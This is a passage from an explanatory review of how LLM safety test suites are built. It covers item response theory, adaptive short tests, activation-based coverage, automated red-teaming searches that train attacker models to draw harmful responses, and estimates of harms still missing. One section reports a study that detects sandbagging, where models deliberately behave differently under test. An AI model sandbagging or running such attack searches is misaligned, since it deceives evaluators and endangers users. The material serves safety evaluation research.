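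The third factor, "contextual harm", is the least convincing. The name is an odd fit for AdvBench, which consists of blunt requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers say the factor names summarise statistical patterns and may not correspond to real traits. One of their criteria for the number of factors supports two, and they treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

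The link between strictness and over-refusal may also depend on the models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes the strong correlations in the larger study, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two studies used different models and prompts, either of which could explain it.

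Safety results also seem harder to summarise than general benchmark results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks those models shared. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their data differently and judges add noise to safety scores.

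Even a single benchmark may measure several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. On three of the leaderboard's four datasets about harmful requests, models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, they passed 67%.

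The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and predicted them from the rest. The average probability assigned to the actual results (a geometric mean, converted from the paper's error scores) was about 63% for the two-parameter formula with one ability per model, 72% for the best single-ability alternative and 77% with three abilities. The three abilities were for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

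Copyright prompts were the most clearly distinct. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. When they left those prompts out, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly.

This is a problem for any short test that treats HarmBench as measuring one ability. Two models with the same overall score may differ widely on copyright, which makes up a quarter of the prompts, and a few prompts chosen to estimate a single score may not reveal the difference.

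### Short and adaptive tests

Item response theory can shorten a test in two ways. A fixed short test uses the same informative prompts for every model. An adaptive test chooses prompts for each model as it goes along:

1. Start by assuming that the model has average ability.
2. Run the prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate from the result, then repeat until the budget runs out.

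A model gets harder prompts after it passes and easier ones after it fails. The share of prompts passed therefore can't be used to compare models, but the ability estimates can, because the formula accounts for prompt difficulty.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their tests on three quarters of the models and tried them on the rest, over 20 random splits. About ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. Running ten prompts instead of the full benchmark cuts the cost by 97% to 99%.

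Most of that saving comes from using a short test, whether its prompts are chosen adaptively or at random. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a random test would need roughly 15 to 23 prompts to match ten adaptive ones, and would still save over 90% of the cost.

The advantage over random selection also fades quickly. With 25 prompts, the adaptive tests had 4% to 21% less error than random subsets. With 50, random subsets estimated the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing did better at estimating the average of all eight benchmarks, where a random subset needed about 55 prompts to match 25 adaptive ones.

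Fixed 25-prompt tests, one for each of the three factors, had mixed results when compared with random subsets of the same size. For refusal strictness, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.062 with random subsets to 0.047 with the fixed test. It fell from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness but hardly changed for contextual harm, from 0.067 to 0.065.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* used 29 to 82 models per benchmark and measured only how well a subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. The table shows the smallest subset size tried at which the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlations for all three kinds of subset at that size.

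| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts in subset | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

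Adaptive testing did best where a few prompts had much higher discrimination than the rest, as in AIR-Bench 2024. On HarmBench, random selection was just as good. On SafetyBench, random subsets reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000. SafetyBench covers seven safety categories, so a method that assumes a single ability may have concentrated on prompts from only some of them. The researchers also had results from only 29 models to calibrate its 11,435 prompts, which may have hurt the adaptive test.

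The paper also argues that ability estimates can separate models at the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread is less impressive than it sounds because the raw scores already show the difference. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one.

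A shortage of models limits both studies. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of a prompt's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many models have answered it. Tens or hundreds of models give much less precise estimates than a large sample of people.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of that discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Test-suite builders who skip that step may select prompts that looked informative by luck.

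### Prompts that every model passes

The main objection to these methods is that a prompt can be useless for ranking models and still be essential to a safety suite. AIR-Bench 2024 covers 314 categories of risk. Six prompts can reproduce its ranking of models with a correlation of 0.91, but if each prompt tests one category, they leave at least 308 untested, and their subtopic recall (the measure from an earlier section) is less than 2%.

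Prompts about rare and severe harms are especially likely to disappear, because developers train models intensively to refuse them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every prompt on which all models had the same result, along with prompts that had no valid answers, which reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067. The June study removed prompts whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less. Because it used at most 82 models, this cut-off removes only prompts that every model passes or every model fails. With 99 models or more, it would also remove a prompt on which exactly one model had responded harmfully, which could be the most important result in the dataset.

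Suppose a suite of 300 prompts has ten about biological weapons, and all 100 models in the calibration sample refuse them. The builder removes the ten as uninformative and makes a 25-prompt test from the others. A new model then gives detailed help with all ten. These failures add 3.3 percentage points to its failure rate on the full suite, but the short test misses them. A random subset of 25 would have about a 59% chance of including at least one of the weapons prompts.

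Keeping the ten prompts in the pool would not solve the problem. Like the weapons prompt in the earlier table, they would provide very little information about an average model, so an adaptive test would leave them until last, and it would be even less likely to use them on a model that was doing well.

The June study defends short tests by arguing that the savings can be used to test on more benchmarks. But this helps with rare harms only if someone uses the savings to test for them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, suggests releasing new versions without "overly easy" prompts. It also warns that newer models may respond differently from those used to choose the prompts, in which case an easy prompt could become informative.

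Item response theory offers a reason to keep some easy prompts. If a model fails easy prompts but passes hard ones, a person-fit statistic can detect this improbable pattern. In exams, such patterns may indicate cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately behaves differently in a test. They instructed models to be extremely cautious either on every prompt or only on some. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the models that were cautious on only some prompts, under each wording of the instruction. It flagged only 35% of those that were cautious on every prompt, because they looked like ordinary models with higher ability. The same check could reveal a model that handles hard fraud prompts well but fails an easy weapons prompt, if the test includes such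 a prompt.

A short test also has the same gaps as the full one. Researchers judge it by how well it predicts the full score, so if the full benchmark has no prompts on privacy, even a short version that predicts the score perfectly will have none. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark with fewer prompts doesn't show that it predicts safety in use. They also have no evidence that the same prompts will stay informative for future models.

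A sensible compromise is to use an adaptive test to track overall changes during development, and to add a fixed set of prompts for every harm type, regardless of how well those prompts distinguish between models. With the 12 AILuminate hazards, ten adaptive prompts plus ten fixed ones per hazard would total 130 prompts. The evaluator should report each failure in the fixed set individually instead of including it only in an average. For the final evaluation, *Random Is Almost Enough?* recommends running the full benchmark where feasible.

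### Coverage inside the model

A model's responses show only whether it passed or failed. Its activations, the numbers its internal units compute while processing a prompt, give much more detail. Two prompts that a model refuses may produce quite different activations, so comparing activations can in principle distinguish between prompts that every model passes.

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that neuron coverage differed significantly between ordinary queries and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and proposed using coverage to remove redundant tests.

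In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most neurons have nothing to do with safety, so counting all of them adds noise. The basic measure also left almost no room for better suites to score higher in their experiments, because an ordinary set of harmful prompts already activated 99% to 100% of neurons.

RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) measures coverage along a small number of directions in a model's activations. Wei and colleagues run a calibration set of about 100 known harmful prompts through the model and record the activations in its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and keep 64 of those directions. In one model, the prompts with the highest values on one direction were mostly about violence and weapons, and those with the highest values on another were about self-harm.

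Each test prompt gets a value on every direction, which shows how far its activations lie from the calibration average in that direction. RACC has six criteria based on these values. The simplest, safety feature coverage, is

SFC = (directions on which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold) ÷ (all directions).

In a toy example with four directions and a threshold of 5, a fraud prompt has values of 7, 1, 0 and 2, and a paraphrase of it has 6, 2, 1 and 1. Together they cover only the first direction, so SFC is 25%. Adding a self-harm prompt with values of 0, 1, 6 and 5.5 would raise SFC to 75%.

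Semantic cluster coverage considers all the directions at once. Wei and colleagues sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their values, then assign each test prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre:

SCC = (clusters with at least one test prompt) ÷ (all clusters).

This works like subtopic recall, but with clusters instead of harm types. A low SCC means the test prompts fall into a few clusters and probably repeat one another.

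### Tests with paraphrases and harmless prompts

A good measure should rise when a suite gains new harmful prompts and barely change when it gains paraphrases or harmless questions. Wei and colleagues tested this on three models of about 7 billion parameters each, using prompts from SORRY-Bench and ORBench-Toxic, a collection of harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage change from the original suite. The neuron column averages five measures, including basic neuron coverage.

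| Prompts added | SFC | SCC | All six RACC criteria | Five neuron measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench: new harmful prompts | +5.2% | +6.0% | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| SORRY-Bench: paraphrases | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| SORRY-Bench: harmless prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| ORBench-Toxic: new harmful prompts | +6.4% | +13.2% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| ORBench-Toxic: paraphrases | +3.7% | +4.9% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
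| ORBench-Toxic: harmless prompts | +0.3% | +1.2% | +2.7% | +43.3% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, so a builder relying on them could raise a suite's measured coverage by adding recipes and homework questions. When harmless prompts replaced part of the SORRY-Bench suite, the neuron average rose by 16.8%, while the RACC average fell by 4.9%.

Harmless prompts inflate RACC scores much less than paraphrases do. On ORBench-Toxic, paraphrases raised the RACC average by more than half as much as new prompts did. One of the six criteria, which counts a direction only if it is among a prompt's two strongest, rose by 15.4% for paraphrases and 15.2% for new prompts. Some of the increase from paraphrases may reflect real differences, because a small language model wrote them and may have changed the requests.

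RACC also responded to the range of harms in a suite, without using labels on the test prompts. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories from two to ten and kept the number of prompts at 100, average SCC rose from 36% to about 62%, while the neuron average hardly changed.

In a more practical test, Wei and colleagues built a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless, and used each measure to decide which batches to pick first. On SORRY-Bench, after half the batches were picked, the best RACC average had a valid ratio of 75%, compared with 25% for the neuron measures. A random order would give about 50%, so the neuron measures did worse than chance. Wei and colleagues did not compare RACC with text embeddings, which need less compute and no access to the model, so it is unclear how much the activations add.

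### Limits of activation coverage

These experiments used small models that are now old: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters each, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that RACC may not work as well on much larger models. RACC also needs access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally provide through public interfaces. Developers could use it on their own models, but most outside evaluators could use it only on models with downloadable weights.

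Coverage depends on both the suite and the model. The same kind of SORRY-Bench suite had an SFC of 53% on Vicuna, 49% on Llama 2 and 99% on Qwen 2.5. Qwen's activations exceeded the fixed threshold so easily that better prompts could hardly raise the score. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that sets the threshold from the calibration data, which should reduce this problem. Even so, a builder can't publish a single RACC figure for a suite, whereas they could publish one for subtopic recall.

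RACC learns its directions from known harms, which is its most serious limitation for rare ones. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two harm categories at a time, then scored 100-prompt suites that each covered two categories. SCC was 17% lower when only one of a suite's categories matched the calibration categories, and 42% lower when neither did, than when both matched.

They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended harms instead of reacting to anything unusual. But it also means a suite that covers unfamiliar harms can score worse than one that repeats familiar ones. If the calibration set has no prompts on biological weapons, a builder who follows the score has less reason to add any to the suite. Including such prompts in the calibration set would correct this, but someone has to notice they are missing first.

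## Finding prompts for harms the pool lacks

Selection methods can't add a harm that the candidate pool lacks. If a pool of 10,000 prompts has none about elder abuse, no suite chosen from it will test for elder abuse. If the list of harm types omits elder abuse too, there will be no unfilled quota to reveal the gap.

People can write the missing prompts, but this is slow, so researchers have tried automated red teaming, in which an attacker model writes prompts and gets a reward when the target model's response is harmful. The attacker soon learns to repeat whatever works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, their attacker succeeded about 1% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.24, based on cosine similarity. After training with harmful responses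 as the main goal, it succeeded 96% of the time, but its diversity score fell to 0.02.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search is a kind of evolutionary computing that keeps the best solution for each combination of features instead of a single best solution overall. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to red teaming with a grid of ten harm types by ten styles of request. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

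1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's harm type and style.
3. Discard the new version if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt draws.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

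Each prompt is compared only with others in the same cell of the grid, so a successful fraud prompt can't replace a weaker one on self-harm. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew harmful responses from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

Self-BLEU, the diversity measure, is lower when prompts share less wording. It was 0.42 with the wording filter in step 3 and 0.79 without it. The harm types and styles overlap, so without the filter the search filled many cells with nearly the same prompt. A full grid may therefore contain fewer than 100 different requests.

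The evidence that the prompts matched their harm types is better. Samvelyan and colleagues also judged responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and counted a success only if the response contained the type of harm assigned to the prompt. By this standard, the success rate was 95% on 300 prompts written against Llama 2. Such figures depend heavily on the judge, though. In another experiment, the team generated 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours. At least one prompt succeeded for 41 of the behaviours according to Llama Guard, but for only 7 according to a second classifier.

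*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that exceeds a harmfulness threshold instead of one per cell. Against one model, this produced 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Several prompts per cell would help an evaluator measure failure rates, if the prompts really differ. The reported diversity score (1 minus Self-BLEU) was about 0.84, similar to Rainbow Teaming's, but Dang and colleagues calculated it for a version with one prompt per cell because Self-BLEU takes a lot of computation on large sets. The score therefore doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts add diversity.

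In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train four attacker models to fill a grid of 14 harm types and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Each attacker covers some of the styles and earns a high reward only if the target's response is harmful and the harm type and style match those requested. The researchers measure diversity as the share of cells with at least one prompt. Across three target models, prompts from two existing datasets filled 11% to 13% of cells, Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%, and the new method filled 96% to 98%.

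This measure resembles subtopic recall, but it counts combinations of harm type and style. A dataset that tests all 14 harm types in a single style fills 14 of the 154 cells, or 9%. The existing datasets could therefore have tested most of the harm types and still scored 11% to 13%, in which case much of the improvement would come from new styles for harms they already covered. Reporting coverage of the 14 harm types separately would show whether this is the case.

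A cell also counts as filled if its prompt draws a harmless response. Wang and colleagues therefore add up the harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1, over all the filled cells. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the existing prompts score a total of 2.2 over about 18 cells, an average of 0.12. The new method found much more effective prompts, which score a total of 93.9 over about 151 cells, an average of 0.62.

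The harm labels are less certain because the same classifier supplied them during training and in the final evaluation, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had an independent model relabel the styles, their method still outperformed the others, but they kept the original harm labels.

Filling more of the grid also can't reveal a harm that is missing from the list of harm types. The 14 types here are the 12 AILuminate hazards plus false election information and abuse of code-running tools. Quality-diversity search works well for filling a known gap, such as a listed harm with no prompts in the pool, but harms that nobody has listed have to be found another way.

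### Generating the goals first

Beutel and colleagues separate the choice of what to ask for from the choice of how to ask. A language model first writes many specific goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the response explains how to launder money. It can also extract goals from old red-team conversations. The researchers then train an attacker to achieve these goals. The attacker attempts each goal several times and gets a higher reward for later attempts that differ in style from earlier ones. To compare styles, the researchers remove the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goals.

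The main advantage for a suite builder is that people can read the goals before anyone runs an attack. They can remove repeats, add harms from their own experience and look for goals that fit no listed harm type. But the list is only as broad as its sources. A language model tends to suggest harms that are common in its training data, and old conversations reflect what earlier red-teamers looked for.

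The trained attackers also mostly failed to meet their assigned goals. The version with the style reward had a diversity score of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the attacker trained mainly on harmfulness. Its success rate was 79% according to a general moderation classifier, but only 3% by the criteria for its assigned goals. A simpler version that made one attempt per goal during training reached 15% by those criteria. The reward averaged the goal criterion with the moderation score, and the attackers often optimized mainly for the moderation score.

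A second task tested whether a model follows instructions planted in outside content, and success was measured only by the goal criterion. The version with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that the combined reward caused more of the problem than the goals did. A builder who uses this approach should count how many goals the finished prompts serve, because a varied list of goals may still produce prompts about only a few harms.

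### Rewards for novelty

Novelty rewards give the attacker a bonus for a prompt that is far from its earlier ones, usually measured by the distance between embeddings. They don't require a grid or a list of goals. An earlier curiosity-based method used the average distance from all past prompts, which becomes a weak incentive as the history grows.

Suppose an attacker is rewarded for each prompt's average distance from all its past prompts. It has written 1,000 prompts and then finds one at a distance of 0.8 from all of them. After it has written that prompt ten times, another copy still has an average distance of 0.79, so it earns almost the same reward as the first. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages the distance to only the 16 nearest past prompts. Ten of those would be exact copies, so the average would fall to 0.30. DiveR-CT also stops rewarding extra harmfulness once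 a response passes a threshold, which leaves the attacker freer to vary its prompts.

When both methods succeeded about 87% of the time, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 for variety of wording and the curiosity method scored 0.57. The average distance between embeddings was 0.38 for DiveR-CT and 0.36 for the curiosity method. Neither score shows how many types of harm the prompts cover, because both measure only the text. Beutel and colleagues also tested the curiosity method and found that its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their apparent diversity.

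DiveR-CT found prompts about cybersecurity, a kind of harm that had not appeared in its main experiments, when Zhao and colleagues switched to a safety classifier with finer categories. They give examples but no count. The result suggests that an attacker can discover only the harms its classifier can detect, however strong the novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues propose adding a classifier for specific harm types to make coverage more even.

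*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether varied text means varied harms. The paper compares prompt sets that put many harms into one template with sets that put one harm into many templates. It scores both with ordinary sentence embeddings and with embeddings from a version of Llama Guard, which reflect the harm in a prompt and its response.

| Source of the diversity score | One template, many harms | Many templates, one harm |
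|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence embeddings | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 |
| Safety classifier's embeddings | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |

Ordinary embeddings mostly gave higher scores to the sets with only one harm. An attacker whose novelty reward is based on these embeddings can score well by inventing new templates for the same request.

RedTopic rewards distance between the classifier's embeddings instead. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, RedTopic and DiveR-CT scored similarly with ordinary embeddings (0.52 and 0.48), but with the classifier's embeddings RedTopic scored 0.14 and DiveR-CT 0.02. However, RedTopic's success rate was lower, at 24% compared with 80%. Across seven target models, RedTopic scored 0.07 to 0.14 with the classifier's embeddings, and DiveR-CT scored 0.01 to 0.04.

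RedTopic also spread its successful attacks more evenly over the 12 AILuminate hazards than comparable methods did, with 21% higher entropy, a measure of evenness. But entropy can rise without the attacks covering any new harm. If the split between fraud and self-harm changes from 90:10 to 50:50, entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. Ding and colleagues also report finding 50% more distinct weaknesses per 100 attempts, but this figure is based on the sum of distances between successful attacks, not a count of weaknesses.

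RedTopic starts each prompt from a piece of ordinary text, such as a Reddit post, and rewards responses that stay close to its subject. This could uncover harms that safety researchers have not thought to list, because the situations come from everyday life. When Ding and colleagues started from the names of standard harm types instead, the classifier-based diversity score doubled to 0.28, but the attack success rate fell to 7%. The diversity score may also miss unfamiliar harms, since the classifier learned to separate the types in its own list.

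*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) first searches for varied prompts, then for prompts that draw more toxic responses, and chooses the final set by both diversity and toxicity. The harmonic mean of the two was 14.6% higher than for the best of four earlier methods. This combined score cannot show how many types of harm the prompts cover.

### New harms or new wording

The results are easier to compare by asking what a better score would mean for a test suite.

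| Study | Diversity measure | Result | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Self-BLEU (lower is better) | 0.42 with the wording filter, 0.79 without | More varied wording |
| Dang and colleagues | 1 − Self-BLEU | About 0.84 with one prompt per cell | More varied wording |
| Wang and colleagues | Filled cells in the grid | 96–98%, up from 11–13% in existing datasets | More combinations of listed harms and styles |
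| Beutel and colleagues | Distance between embeddings | 0.14, compared with 0.02 for training mainly on harmfulness | More varied text |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wording; distance between embeddings | 0.75 and 0.38 at 87% success | More varied text |
| Ding and colleagues | Distance between a safety classifier's embeddings | 0.07–0.14, compared with 0.01–0.04 for DiveR-CT | More varied harms, as far as the classifier can tell |
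| Lee and Lee | Harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity | 14.6% above the best earlier method | A better balance of the two |

None of these measures counts harm types missing from the original list. To count them, people would have to label the successful attacks without using the list, as suggested earlier for public red teaming. Comparing how many new types each method finds in the same number of attempts would be much more useful to a suite builder than another comparison of Self-BLEU scores.

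Test builders can also search by the tools available to an AI agent, since they can list every tool but probably never every harm. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, map which tools can produce inputs for other tools, then sample sequences of tools from the map. Across four leading models, their method used an average of 41.5% of the 914 tools in a simulated environment, compared with 13.9% and 23.7% for two earlier methods.

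But covering more tools doesn't necessarily reveal more kinds of failure. The 192 harmful cases came from 190 different planned sequences, and Jung and colleagues point out that such measures do not count distinct causes of failure. For example, if an agent never checks who will receive a file, that one weakness could cause failures in dozens of sequences.

Newly found prompts should go into the candidate pool, not straight into the suite, because the search tailored them to one target. On average, about half of Rainbow Teaming's prompts also worked on other models, but the results varied widely. Prompts developed against Llama 2 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but those developed against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A suite full of such prompts would make the original target look worse than its competitors. The builder can record which model each prompt was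 developed against and write fresh prompts for any new harm type, which is useful to know about even if the original prompt works on only one model.

### When to stop searching

A search could go on indefinitely, so the builder needs some idea of what another round would find. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects and wonder how many species they have missed. A standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

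chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) ÷ (items seen).

If a red-team exercise produces 200 failures, and 12 of them belong to harm types that appear only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. This is because if we set aside each failure in turn and compared its type with those of the other 199, it would look new in 12 of the 200 cases.

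The figure is the chance that a failure, rather than a prompt, reveals a new type. If 20% of prompts cause a failure, about 1.2% of prompts will reveal a new type, so the builder should expect to run about 83 prompts to find one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of running and judging them.

A related formula, Chao's estimate, gives a rough minimum for the number of types still missing. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 12 harm types appeared once and 8 appeared twice, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 8), or 9 missing types.

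Neither formula includes severity. A harm type that accounts for 0.5% of failures has a 37% chance of not appearing among 200 failures (0.995^200), and it could be the most dangerous type. A low estimate is therefore a reason to stop a general search, but not a targeted search for a severe harm that experts consider plausible.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers label failures. If they must assign every failure to one of 12 listed hazards, all 12 will probably soon appear more than once, and the estimate will be 0% even if many unlisted harms remain. Reviewers therefore need to be able to add types. Labelling mistakes can also make the estimate too high. If three of the 12 single cases are really mislabelled fraud, the correct estimate is 9 ÷ 200, or 4.5%.

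### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing formula assumes that each failure is an independent random draw from the same source. The search methods in this section all violate that assumption, because they use earlier results to decide what to try next.

If, after the first 200 failures, the attacker writes 800 successful variations on one familiar fraud prompt, the estimate falls from 6% to 1.2% (12 ÷ 1,000), even though those variations give no information about other harms. A novelty reward can raise the estimate, because it discourages the attacker from returning to a harm and so more types appear only once.

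The formula is meaningless for a quality-diversity grid because the grid's design determines the result. If each of 100 cells holds one successful prompt and every cell counts as a type, all 100 types appear exactly once. The formula then gives a 100% chance of a new type, even though the grid has no empty cells. If only the ten harm types count, each appears ten times and the estimate is 0%.

X-AgentRed is an example of this dependence. After finding a harmful sequence, it swaps some of the tools but keeps the steps and conditions that caused the harm. These variations succeeded 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for randomly sampled sequences, so they add failures but not necessarily new kinds of failure. Jung and colleagues treat their five rounds as a single adaptive run rather than independent trials. A flattening discovery curve from such a run may mean that few harms remain, or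 only that the attacker has started repeating similar attacks.

A builder can avoid most of these problems by separating the search from the estimate. After a period of searching, they can freeze the attacker, have it write prompts independently with the same instructions, and label the first 200 failures. If the estimate is still high, they can resume the search and then take another fresh sample. But the result applies only to that attacker and target model. If the attacker never writes about elder abuse, taking more samples from it won't reveal the gap.

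### Estimates from software testing

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies species estimates to fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like a trapped insect, and each newly reached part of the code is like a new species. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) finds that estimates designed for fuzzers that don't learn from earlier inputs substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that do, and it proposes corrections. Estimates for automated red teaming could have the same bias, although harm types are much harder to identify than lines of code.

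Capture–recapture is another method from ecology, and software engineers have used it since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same document. Two red teams would search separately and compare the harm types they find. Suppose one team finds 20 types, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still missing.

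This estimate works even if each team adapts its search, as long as the teams do so independently and every harm type is about equally easy to find. In practice, some types are more obvious than others, and both teams will tend to find those, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The bias will be worse if both teams use the same attacker model or start from the same harm list, so the teams should differ as much as possible in their tools, languages and professional backgrounds.

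## How many prompts each harm type needs

Once the candidate pool covers every listed harm type, the builder has to decide how many prompts of each type to use. That number depends on whether it is the harm type or the failure that is rare.

Suppose one harmful request in 10,000 concerns biological weapons, and a model gives harmful help with half of those. A random sample of 1,000 harmful requests would probably include no weapons requests, but ten weapons prompts would reveal the weakness 99.9% of the time. Diversification solves this problem by including those ten prompts in the suite. Now suppose fraud requests are common, and the model fails at random on one in 10,000 of them. A suite with 500 fraud prompts has a 95% chance of showing no failures, however varied the prompts are. Finding such failures takes more trials, or trials aimed at the conditions in which the model fails.

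Running each prompt only once can miss many rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and to 74.0% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

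### What a clean result shows

If a model fails on a share p of prompts and the results are independent, its chance of passing all n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all ten prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 26%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. For 30 or more prompts, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of prompts. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

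| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, so a model that refuses all ten in a category could still fail on a quarter of similar prompts. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% if the model had no failures and the prompts were independent. Any failure raises the bound, which is 39% for one failure in ten prompts.

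### An audit of eight suites

In July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, applied this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites. Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit compares the suites' sizes, not their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, for example, and the 2,100 SafetyBench questions are multiple choice.

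Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate if a model passes them all. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate by the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

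Comparing two models is much harder. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, testing with AdvBench would detect the difference 22.6% of the time, and testing with the largest suite would detect it 59.3% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. If the less safe model fails at rate p and the safer one at half that rate, the ratio of their chances of a clean result is

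[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n.

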